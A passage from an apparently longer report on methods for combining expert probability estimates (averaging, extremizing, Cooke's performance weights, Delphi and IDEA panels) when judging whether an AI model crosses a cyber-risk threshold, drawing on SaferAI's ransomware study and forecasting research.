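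The median depends even more on the make-up of this panel, because when a panel splits into two camps, the median is the view of the larger one. If one of the Group A experts who said 70% had been in Group B and had ended up at 38% like the others there, the mean would have fallen from 58.2% to 51.8% and the median from 70% to 38%.

The median is less affected than the mean by a single stray answer. On the easiest puzzle, one expert initially said 75% while the other six were between 25% and 35%. The initial mean was 35% and the median was 28%. After the discussion, the stray expert came down to 30%, close to the initial median. A developer might therefore prefer the median if it expects occasional misreadings, and the mean if it expects real disagreement.

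No averaging formula can correct for experts understanding the question differently. Murray and colleagues found that participants were unsure how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or had solved it once. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the experts share. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each new puzzle because the researchers had presented the puzzles in order of difficulty. If this affected everyone, a larger panel would have had the same bias.

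### When averaging is too timid

Sometimes the experts' combined evidence supports a figure higher than any of them gave. Suppose a model seems, before any testing, to have an even chance of meeting a threshold. One specialist tests it on browsers, and another, who has not seen those results, tests it on phone software. Each arrives at 70%. The mean, the median and the log-odds pool of their estimates are all 70%.

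But each specialist has found separate evidence pointing the same way. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so each set of tests multiplied the original even odds by 7/3. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, which is a probability of about 84%.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrated the problem with two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. If someone picks a coin at random, flips it and gets heads, the probability that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. If two forecasters saw that same flip, the best combined estimate is still 2/3, but if they saw different flips of the coin that both landed heads, it is 4/5. Each forecaster reports 2/3 in both cases, so nobody can choose the right combined estimate from their answers alone.

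The same example helps explain a mathematical result about the linear pool. An expert is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that when calibrated experts give different forecasts, any weighted average of them is necessarily uncalibrated.

To see why, suppose each of the two forecasters sees their own flip of the coin. A forecaster who sees heads gives a 2/3 probability that the coin is two-headed, and one who sees tails gives 0, because tails proves that the coin is fair. Both are perfectly calibrated. When both see heads, their mean is 2/3, but the coin is two-headed 80% of the time. When only one sees heads, the mean is 1/3, but the coin is never two-headed. The mean is too close to 1/2 in both cases. The log-odds pool correctly gives 0 when one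 forecaster has seen tails, but like the mean, it gives 2/3 when both have seen heads.

Forecasters often correct this underconfidence by extremizing, which means pushing an average further towards 0% or 100%. With the log-odds pool, they multiply L by a number greater than 1 before converting it back into a probability. A multiplier of 2 turns the two specialists' 70% into 84%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes extremizing the log-odds pool as a state-of-the-art method and cites studies in which extremizing improved real forecasts.

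If a model initially seemed unlikely to cross the threshold, averaging and extremizing can both understate the probability that it does. Suppose the starting probability was 20%, and two specialists with independent evidence each raised it to 40%. Each set of evidence multiplied the odds by 8/3, from 1 to 4 up to 2 to 3. Together they bring the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%. The ordinary average is 40%. Extremizing it towards the nearer end of the scale, with a multiplier of 2 on the log odds, gives 31%, which is even further from 64%. A developer that holds back models above 50% would release this one under either method, even though the combined evidence puts it above that line.

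*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) avoids this by moving the average away from the marginal mean, which is roughly what someone would predict with no specific evidence about the case. Here, the average would move up from 20%. But someone then has to choose the starting probability, and experts may disagree about that too.

The case for correcting the average also weakens if experts are overconfident. Ranjan and Gneiting's result assumes calibrated experts, but real ones may give estimates that are too extreme. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work showing that a linear pool may be better calibrated than its members when they tend to be overconfident, because averaging pulls the estimate towards the middle and partly offsets their error. A developer would need past estimates and their outcomes to find the right correction, but few disputes about cyber thresholds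 have ended with an agreed answer.

### When experts share the same evidence

Extremizing fails if the experts have all seen the same evidence, because it counts that evidence more than once. Suppose nine experts read the same report on a model's tests, and each moves from a 50% to a 70% probability that the model crosses the threshold. If the report is their only evidence, the combined probability is still 70%. If the developer treats them as nine independent sources, it multiplies the odds by 7/3 nine times and gets more than 99.9%.

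Experts on a threshold panel would often be in this position, since they would probably all work from the developer's test results. SaferAI's experts all read the same summaries. Extremizing their log-odds pool for the hardest puzzle with a modest multiplier of 1.5 would raise it from 59% to 63%, over the invented 60% line, without any new information. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* explains that an average needs little extremizing when it comes from a team working closely together and a lot when the forecasts come from very different sources. A developer could record what each expert had seen before deciding whether to extremize.

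Shared evidence also limits how much the experts' errors cancel out. Statisticians describe the relationship between two experts' errors with a correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. If every pair of experts has the same correlation and they are equally accurate, then averaging n of them is as good as averaging this many independent experts:

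n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine experts with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8 independent ones. Adding more people like them hardly helps:

| Experts on the panel | Effective number if ρ = 0.2 | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent experts cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many experts the developer recruits. The idea goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) called the result surprising because one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

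Correlations between experts vary widely across real panels. *Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (Kallen and Cooke, 2002) used questions with known answers to check whether experts on 28 panels tended to be too high or too low on the same questions. The average correlation was about 0.55 among eight experts on how radioactive material disperses after a nuclear accident, and 0.32 among five property investment managers. If the sizes of their errors were correlated to about the same degree, the eight nuclear experts were worth about 1.6 independent experts and the five managers about 2.2, so the smaller panel held more information.

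Kallen and Cooke could rule out independence in only about half of the panels, which they thought was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. However, they mostly detected dependence in panels that had answered many checkable questions, so they may have missed it elsewhere. Modeling the correlation between experts does not necessarily help. When they tried a more complex formula that does this, it scored much worse on calibration than an equal-weight average in the nuclear case and worse in the property case.

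SaferAI's pilot suggests that experts' estimates can become correlated within an afternoon. For Just Another Pickle Jail, the second-hardest puzzle, the first estimates were 55%, 40% and 60% in Group A and 35% and 32% in Group B. After five minutes of discussion, they were 60%, 55% and 60% in Group A and 33% and 33% in Group B. The gap between Group A's lowest estimate and Group B's highest grew from 5 points to 22, leaving the panel closer to two opinions than five. One Group B expert wrote that, because of the discussion, they should focus more on whether a puzzle was like a real network and less on its difficulty.

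When five experts all say 70%, their agreement gives a developer much stronger support for that estimate if they had separate evidence than if they persuaded each other. Cooke also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. One way to keep experts from influencing each other is to collect and average their estimates before any discussion, but then nobody could correct misunderstandings like the stray 75%.

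If a developer short of human specialists fills the panel with AI models, their judgments may be much less independent than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, and established methods for combining their votes more cleverly recovered little of the accuracy lost to the correlation. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the task was far from cybersecurity, but a developer would need evidence that newer models' errors were less alike before counting them as separate experts.

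### Why a risk model needs one combined distribution

A developer may also need to combine expert opinion into a single result for use in a larger calculation. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the cyber thresholds in AI companies' policies. They criticised the companies for treating thresholds as strict yes-or-no points and for leaving vague words such as "meaningful" undefined. They argued that thresholds should be quantitative and based on probabilities.

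They proposed calculating those probabilities with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables. One variable might be the quality of the malware a model writes and another the skill of the attacker. Each variable has a set of possible states, each with a probability, and the links show how one variable affects the next. When new evidence such as a test result is added, the software updates the probabilities throughout the network. The final variable might give the chance that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

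Jackson and colleagues wrote that the aim of consulting experts is "to produce a single probability distribution" representing their current opinion. The network needs one set of probabilities for each variable, so it cannot use a divided estimate in which three experts think 72% and two think 38%. They also cited research suggesting that simple ways of combining estimates work better than unnecessarily complex ones, which favours something like an average.

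The combined distribution can preserve the disagreement between experts. If each expert assigns probabilities to a range of possible values, a linear pool of those distributions can have two peaks, one for each camp. A developer could keep the full distribution in the network and see how much the final risk depends on which camp is right, which it couldn't do if it first reduced the panel's estimates to a mean of 58.2%.

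Averaging too early can also distort the result. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert gives the attackers a 70% chance at each while another gives them 40%. The first expert's overall probability of success is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, and the second's is 6.4%, for a mean of 20.4%. If the developer instead averages the experts at each step, it gets 55% three times and an overall probability of 16.6%. With a threshold of 20%, the model would be over it by the first method and under it by the second. Experts who give high or low estimates for one step may well do the same for the others, as the two groups in SaferAI's pilot did from puzzle to puzzle, so it is safer to work out each expert's overall figure first and then average.

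A network would also make an average look better supported than it is. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that data on AI-enabled attacks is often unavailable and that experts frequently disagree about how severe the threats are. They also suggested weighting expert estimates by the experts' confidence where data is sparse. That would abandon equal weighting in favour of confident experts, who are not always accurate.

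## The case for giving more weight to experts with a tested record

An equal-weight average gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. A developer can instead use performance weighting, which means testing its experts on questions with checkable answers and giving more weight to those who do better. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the best-known method, the classical model, and researchers have used it to study volcanoes, nuclear accidents and food-borne disease.

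### How Cooke's classical model works

The organisers begin by asking the experts seed questions, typically about ten, from the experts' own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For example, the organisers might ask how many of 226 hacking challenges a new model will solve.

Experts answer each question with their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which are the numbers they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. An expert who answers 30, 60 and 110 is therefore 90% sure that the model will solve between 30 and 110 challenges.

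The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's confidence is justified, the true answers should fall below the 5% quantile about 5% of the time, in each of the two middle bins about 45% of the time, and above the 95% quantile about 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula. If N is the number of seed questions, s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell in each bin, and p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares, then:

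T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁ / p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄ / p₄)]

C = 1 − F(T)

An empty bin adds nothing to T. F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score, C, is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit the pattern at least this badly by chance. It ranges from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).

An expert could be well calibrated but unhelpful, for example by giving very wide ranges. The classical model therefore also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the organisers take the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, and usually extend it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of this range that an expert's four bins occupy, the expert's information on that question is:

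I = p₁ ln(p₁ / r₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄ / r₄)

The information score is the average of I over all the seed questions. If an expert's 90% interval is in the middle of the range and covers 24% of it, I is about 1. If it covers only 8%, I is about 2.

The organisers then multiply the two scores, but give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, α:

w = C × (information score) if C ≥ α, and w = 0 if C < α

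They divide each expert's w by the total so that the weights add up to 1, and use these weights in a linear pool. To choose α, they try different values, score each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the value that gives the pool the highest combined score.

According to Cooke, the cut-off is needed so that experts get their best long-run score by stating what they really believe. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether they have that incentive on each question. The calibration score depends on how many answers fall in each bin, but not on which ones. An expert with a rough idea of the answers could therefore improve a poor score by deliberately setting the median too high on some questions and too low on others. A long-run incentive also gives limited assurance when there are only ten questions.

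### A worked example with ten seed questions

Suppose a malware analyst and a penetration tester each answer ten seed questions. The table shows how many of the true answers fell in each of their bins.

| | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Malware analyst | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10.62 | 0.014 |
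| Penetration tester | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |

The analyst's T is:

20 × [0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.05)] = 10.62

The analyst was overconfident. Only one true answer in ten should have been outside the analyst's 90% intervals, but five were.

Suppose the analyst's narrow ranges have an information score of 2 and the tester's wider ones have a score of 1. The analyst's combined score is 0.014 × 2 = 0.028, and the tester's is 0.68 × 1 = 0.68. Dividing each by the total gives the analyst about 4% of the weight and the tester about 96%. A cut-off above 0.014 would reduce the analyst's weight to zero.

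If the analyst puts the chance that a model crosses the threshold at 80% and the tester puts it at 20%, the equal-weight average is 50% and the performance-weighted average is about 22%.

The analyst's higher information score makes little difference because calibration scores vary much more. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies and found that the best expert's calibration score was, on a geometric average, 890,000 times the worst expert's. The calibration score is also sensitive to single answers. If one of the two answers above the analyst's 95% quantile had been just below it, the analyst's calibration score would have risen to 0.047 and their weight to 12%.

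### Whether the weights improve on a simple average

Performance weights did better than equal weights on the seed questions in 32 of the 33 studies. This is weak evidence, because the organisers had used the same questions to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) made the same objection to an earlier comparison by Cooke and a colleague. It added that the two had measured success with the same formula that produces the weights, which may have favoured their method.

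Clemen tested the weights on questions that had not helped to set them. For each study, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and checked how well the new pool predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 21% of the time by chance. Other researchers later extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but found no significant advantage when they extended it to 40. Cooke disputed their figures, which often differed greatly from the published ones.

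Colson and Cooke replied that testing by removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. With one of the tails removed, the first expert appears to have done four times as well, and the pool's probability of heads rises to 68%. The pool is then scored on the missing tail, to which it gives only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Each time, the experts who did badly on the missing question gain weight just before the pool is scored on it.

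Colson and Cooke therefore removed more questions at once. They set the weights with about 80% of a study's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split of that size. Performance weights had the higher average combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. When they added 40 earlier studies and used splits of every size, performance weights did better in 54 of 73.

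These results support the method, but they confirm Clemen's suspicion that its advantage shrinks on new questions. The performance-weighted pool's combined score was typically 3.36 times the equal-weight pool's on the questions that had set the weights, and 1.44 times on new ones. On new questions, its calibration was worse than the equal-weight pool's, and its combined score was higher only because its information score was about twice as high.

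A developer worried about misses may not want that tradeoff, because a narrower distribution can assign too little probability to the model being dangerous. But performance weights also seem to improve the central estimate. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis of 75 million predictions on new questions, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median 74% of the time. This result doesn't depend on Cooke's scoring formula, so it partly answers the complaint that he was judging his method by its own standard.

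The method worked best when the panel included at least one well-calibrated expert. In studies where the best expert had a calibration score above 0.05, the typical advantage on new questions was 1.54, compared with 1.14 in the other studies. Colson and Cooke found no clear relationship between the advantage and the number of experts or seed questions.

Well-calibrated experts are rare. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recalculated the calibration scores of 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75% were below 0.05. This supports testing experts, but it also means a small panel may contain nobody who deserves most of the weight.

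### Track records in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test people on many questions over months or years. The Good Judgment Project won a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, after selecting a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 participants for their earlier accuracy. Colson and Cooke pointed out that this amounts to giving the other 98% a weight of zero. The win is encouraging for performance weighting, but it doesn't by itself show how much the selection contributed.

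A cybersecurity tournament allows a more direct comparison. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) reports the results of 18 months of predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The site calculated the median of all forecasts and a second estimate that gave more weight to people with better records and adjusted for calibration. On a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1, the median averaged 0.43 on yes-or-no questions and the weighted estimate averaged 0.64. Always giving the right answer a 67% chance would match the median's score, and always giving it a 78% chance would match the weighted estimate's.

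The weighted estimate's advantage was much smaller elsewhere on the site. Across about 1,500 yes-or-no questions on all subjects, the weighted estimate scored 0.33 and the median scored 0.29. On about 1,300 questions with numerical answers, both scored 1.44.

The large difference in the cyber tournament may be partly due to its questions. Of the 31 yes-or-no questions that resolved, 30 resolved to "no". Any adjustment that pushed low forecasts closer to zero would have improved the score, no matter who made the forecasts. Someone who routinely dismissed the chance of a major attack would also have earned an excellent record, without showing any ability to recognise the rare case when one was coming. A developer that used such a record to choose its experts could give the most weight to habitual sceptics just when a model crosses a threshold for the first time.

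### Performance weights in cyber and AI studies

No published study seems to have used performance weights to decide whether an AI model crosses a cyber threshold, or to estimate cyber risk from AI more generally. The nearest precedent is *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (2012), which interviewed information security experts, asking both calibration questions and questions about cyber risk, and used the results to set starting probabilities for models of cyber attacks.

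More recent studies have combined experts differently. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), SaferAI's researchers calculated the risk separately from each expert's answers and merged the results into a mixture. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes their approach, includes simple calibration exercises, but only to train experts who are new to probabilities. These exercises could be made into a test with little extra work if the questions were about cybersecurity.

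*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses unequal weights, but bases them on how experts rate their own expertise. It acknowledges that doing arithmetic with these ratings isn't strictly valid. A more basic problem is that the malware analyst in the worked example might well have given themselves the top rating.

### Which seed questions could test cyber experts

Benchmark scores are the easiest source of seed questions. The organisers can hide one model's score, show the experts how other models did, and ask them to predict the missing figure. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) did this in *Scalable Delphi* with AI panels instead of people. Each panel was one model playing five different experts. The study used three hacking benchmarks, the largest of which covers 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects.

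The panels' average predictions were typically within about 6 percentage points of the true score for the two strongest models tested, both from 2025. The panellists were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they considered plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warned against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. But human experts whose 90% intervals contained the true value that often would get low calibration scores, even if their best guesses were accurate.

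On one of the benchmarks, the largest errors came when the hidden model was better than every model the panel had seen. Threshold decisions usually involve this situation, because they tend to concern a developer's newest and strongest model. A developer should therefore include some seed questions whose answers lie beyond the range of the examples.

Another possible seed question is how long attackers will take to exploit a particular flaw after its disclosure. This is closer to real harm than a benchmark score, but the recorded answer is only the date someone noticed an attack. That date is also weak evidence about AI unless investigators can establish what tools the attackers used. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, found that the usual databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part, and that attacks carried out without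 AI are becoming harder to identify, which makes it difficult to test predictions of uplift.

Counts of cyber incidents have similar problems. Sources can differ widely in their estimates of damage, and may stop publishing a figure. Six of the 43 questions in the White Hat tournament never got a clear answer, in some cases because a company had discontinued the statistic needed to answer them.

### When seed questions have a common cause

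Ten seed questions may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. If all ten are about how well this year's models will do on hacking tests, one surprise, such as unexpectedly fast progress, could shift every answer in the same direction. An expert who misjudged only the overall pace would then appear to have been wrong ten times.

The usual calibration formula assumes that the questions are independent. In Calleo's simulations, about 5% of perfectly calibrated experts should have scored below 0.05, but up to 14% did on ten related questions and up to 68% did on 100. In three real studies that asked about the same quantities in different regions and periods, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

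A simple correction replaces N in the formula with the effective number of questions. If the ten questions in the worked example were equivalent to only five independent ones, the analyst's calibration score would rise from 0.014 to 0.15 and the tester's from 0.68 to 0.86. The analyst's weight would rise from 4% to 26%, and the pooled probability that the model crosses the threshold would rise from 22% to about 36%. However, Calleo found that estimates of the effective number depended heavily on assumptions about how the questions were related, so experts could disagree about the correction as well.

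### Whether a good record carries over to threshold decisions

Colson and Cooke tested whether experts who did well on some seed questions also did well on others from the same study. They could rarely check the experts' answers to the questions the studies were meant to address, because people consult experts mainly when the answer is unavailable. For a threshold decision, seed questions also can't show how many systems count as "many" in OpenAI's Critical definition.

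A test could also cover the wrong subject. In SaferAI's 2025 pilot, the groups disagreed about how much a model's abilities would help criminals. Predicting benchmark scores would not have shown which group was right, so the organisers would have needed questions about real intrusions.

A developer could narrow the gap by rewriting the threshold question as a quantity. It could name 20 hardened systems, specify the time and computing power available, and ask the experts how many the model could break into without help. If its policy defined "many" as ten or more, the pooled distribution would give the probability that the model crosses the threshold. The experts would then be answering the same kind of question as in the test, and the developer would have to set the cutoff of ten openly, as a policy decision.

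Records may also go out of date quickly. The classical model tests experts in the same exercise as the main questions, so its results provide little evidence of how long a good score remains useful. OpenAI's models improved so quickly on capture-the-flag tasks in 2025 that an expert who understood their abilities in August could have been badly wrong by November. Knowledge of how gangs operate or how companies defend their networks probably lasts longer.

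The best solution may be to test the experts again for each model, using the developer's own unpublished results. For example, before showing the panel Astra's results, OpenAI could have asked how many of Irregular's challenges Astra would solve and how many hours its first successful browser exploit would take. Such questions are recent and relevant, and their answers already exist. But the answers all depend on the strength of one model, so the problem of related questions would be severe. The developer would also choose the questions that determine whose opinion counts, and anyone who had worked on the tests would already know the answers.

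### When one expert gets nearly all the weight

The classical model often gives most of the weight to one or two people. Calleo describes a study of political violence in which one of 15 experts received 98.2% of the weight. All 15 had calibration scores below 0.001, so that expert was only the best of a poor group. In a study of oil markets and economic growth, one expert with a calibration score of 0.011 received all the weight.

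Cooke argued that giving an expert no weight does not mean rejecting them, because a smaller group may already cover what they know. He also recommended checking how much the result changes when individual experts are removed. A developer could run that check before deciding. If removing one person would turn a no-go into a go, the verdict depends on that person's judgment. Their score on the seed questions is at least a reason for choosing them, but their blind spots or conflicts of interest could still affect the result.

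Spreading the weight more widely may also improve accuracy. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts and compared their predictions on new questions, using a standard measure of error instead of Cooke's combined score. With the cut-off chosen in the usual way, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the pool did little or no better than an equal-weight average. Without a cut-off, the equivalent of about three to five experts shared the weight, and the error was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights.

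Even without the cut-off, the malware analyst would have had only 4% of the weight. Suppose the analyst thought the model was over the threshold because they had seen it break into a hardened system, and the tester had not seen this. The analyst's poor score on ten other questions would justify doubting their 80% estimate, but not ignoring what they saw. Performance weights measure how well people judge their own uncertainty across a set of questions, so they cannot show who has the crucial evidence on this one.

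## The case for a panel that discusses and seeks agreement

In a panel, the malware analyst who saw the model break into a hardened system could describe this to the penetration tester, who could then revise their 20% estimate. A developer that convenes a panel hopes to combine the experts' knowledge as well as their estimates.

### What discussion can add to an average

Discussion can show whether two experts are relying on the same evidence, which no formula can determine from their estimates alone. The two specialists who each reached 70%, one by testing browsers and the other by testing phones, could establish that their evidence was separate and raise their estimates towards 84%.

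Discussion can also correct an expert's understanding of the evidence. An expert who had heard only about Astra's first browser exploit might have put the probability too high, and averaging would have included that estimate unchanged. In a discussion, someone could have mentioned that the exploited browser build lacked some of the public version's protections.

Experts also misread questions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) put 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef to 76 people, who discussed their answers in eight groups. One question was how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find, on average, in each two-minute tow. One participant answered 60, then explained during the discussion that this was a mistake and changed it to 0.6, much closer to the survey's result of 0.14.

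In a group of nine, that correction alone would lower the mean by 6.6. Australian marine scientists treat 0.22 starfish per tow as the start of an outbreak, so a single slip could have raised the group's average to about 30 times that threshold when the true figure was below it. Using the median would have removed the slip's effect, but not fixed the ambiguous wording of two of the 14 questions, which seemed to have caused large differences between participants' answers. The facilitator clarified both questions before the second round.

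Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The group averages benefited less, with six groups improving and two getting worse. When individuals revised a best estimate, they typically moved closer to the truth 67% of the time, compared with 52% for the groups' averages. This may be because averaging had already cancelled some of the errors that discussion corrected. The groups also judged their uncertainty slightly better after discussion. Their 80% intervals contained the true answer about 77% of the time, up from 69%.

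Hemming and colleagues had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from participants answering twice. But other research also favours structured discussion. The review *Forecasting* (2020) cites evidence that groups using the Delphi method are more accurate than those using unstructured methods. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* cites work in which a similar procedure helped people predict which research findings would replicate.

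### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and estimate again. They usually stay anonymous and don't have to meet. The rounds continue until the answers converge or clearly won't. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a study in which 20 security practitioners considered defences against social engineering (tricking people into giving attackers access). After three rounds, they had converged on three main problem areas and a set of countermeasures.

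The organisers of a Delphi study should decide before the first round how close the answers must be to count as agreement. Otherwise they could stop when the panel reaches the answer they want. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* warns that Delphi supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger", and this limit applies even when the study is well run.

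IDEA, the protocol that SaferAI's pilot followed, stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then discuss the results and give a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the answers mathematically. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) recommend 10 to 20 experts in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run clinical trials. They found that 15 minutes was generally enough to discuss two quantities. When combining the answers, the organisers can weight the experts equally or, as *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) notes, use Cooke's performance weights.

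The Sheffield framework also begins with private estimates, but the group must then agree on a single probability distribution. The European Food Safety Authority uses it to assess risks in food. Its report *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects* explains that the group should describe what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion, rather than an average or a compromise. An expert could therefore accept the group's answer as a fair reading of the evidence while privately holding a somewhat different view. The authority recommends no more than six to eight experts.

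Suppose that, after discussion, five experts put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 30%, 35%, 40%, 60% and 70%. The three procedures would treat these answers differently:

| Procedure | What counts as agreement | Result for this panel |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answers close enough to meet a limit set in advance, such as a spread of 20 points | No agreement yet, because the spread is 40 points |
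| IDEA | A shared understanding of the question | A mean of 47% |
| Sheffield | One answer that the group accepts as a rational impartial observer's view | Perhaps 60%, if the group finds the case for the higher estimates stronger |

If the developer holds back models above 50%, the IDEA result would allow the release and the Sheffield result would block it. The Delphi organisers would have to run another round or report that the panel had not agreed. In practice, the methods can differ less than this. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* describes a version of Delphi that ends, like IDEA, with a mathematical combination of the final answers.

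### SaferAI's study of AI-enabled ransomware

The study closest to a threshold panel is SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025). It examined how much AI would help a criminal group of about ten people, with a budget of around $1 million, to attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. In the scenario, the criminals break in through a flaw in a public web application, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom.

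SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, giving private estimates before and after an online workshop led by experienced forecasters.

The researchers broke the risk into factors such as the number of criminal groups, how often each one attacks, its chance of success at each step, and the cost to the victim. The scenario had ten factors, and the experts had to consider each one at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give as many as 50 estimates per round, with a plausible range, a confidence level and a reason for each.

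The workshop brought out knowledge that an AI specialist might lack. Some participants argued that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. The LockBit gang, for example, had asked prospective partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a model that writes better malware doesn't remove that requirement. Others replied that new groups might operate without an established gang by using old, publicly available ransomware. Participants also disagreed about whether a model that was very good at hacking would be equally good at negotiating a ransom.

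The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, than for probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. The disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. It still matters to a developer estimating expected damage, who needs both quantities and probabilities.

SaferAI also checked whether experts were less certain when they were further from the rest of the group. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between the distance of their best guess from the group's mean and the width of their plausible range. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. An expert near 0.8 tended to give wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, while one near 0.08 showed almost no such tendency.

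A low correlation may be a sign of overconfidence, but an expert who has seen important evidence that the others lack has good reason to be confident in a view far from the group's. The correlation measures how experts respond to disagreement, not whether they are right, and SaferAI acknowledged that all nine could be far from the truth.

The experts' combined distribution of total risk had a long upper tail. Its mean was above the middle half of the values, so a relatively small share of very high values had a large effect on it. For example, suppose a distribution gives a 95% chance of $10 million in damage a year and a 5% chance of $1 billion. The mean is $59.5 million, almost six times the median. If a developer reported only the median, it would leave out most of the expected damage, but the mean alone would hide how much that figure depends on the unlikely case.

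The workshop did not remove the disagreement, although Lorenz and Fritz later found that a measure of the spread within the panel had fallen from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. Some answers were also odd. One expert estimated AI-assisted risk at a third of the baseline without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. The experts had many questions to answer and may have given each one little attention. SaferAI advised against using its exact figures to make decisions.

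### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI built nine risk scenarios but could consult a human panel on only the ransomware one. For the others, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. The researchers ran only one round because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The simulated experts also varied less than the human experts did.

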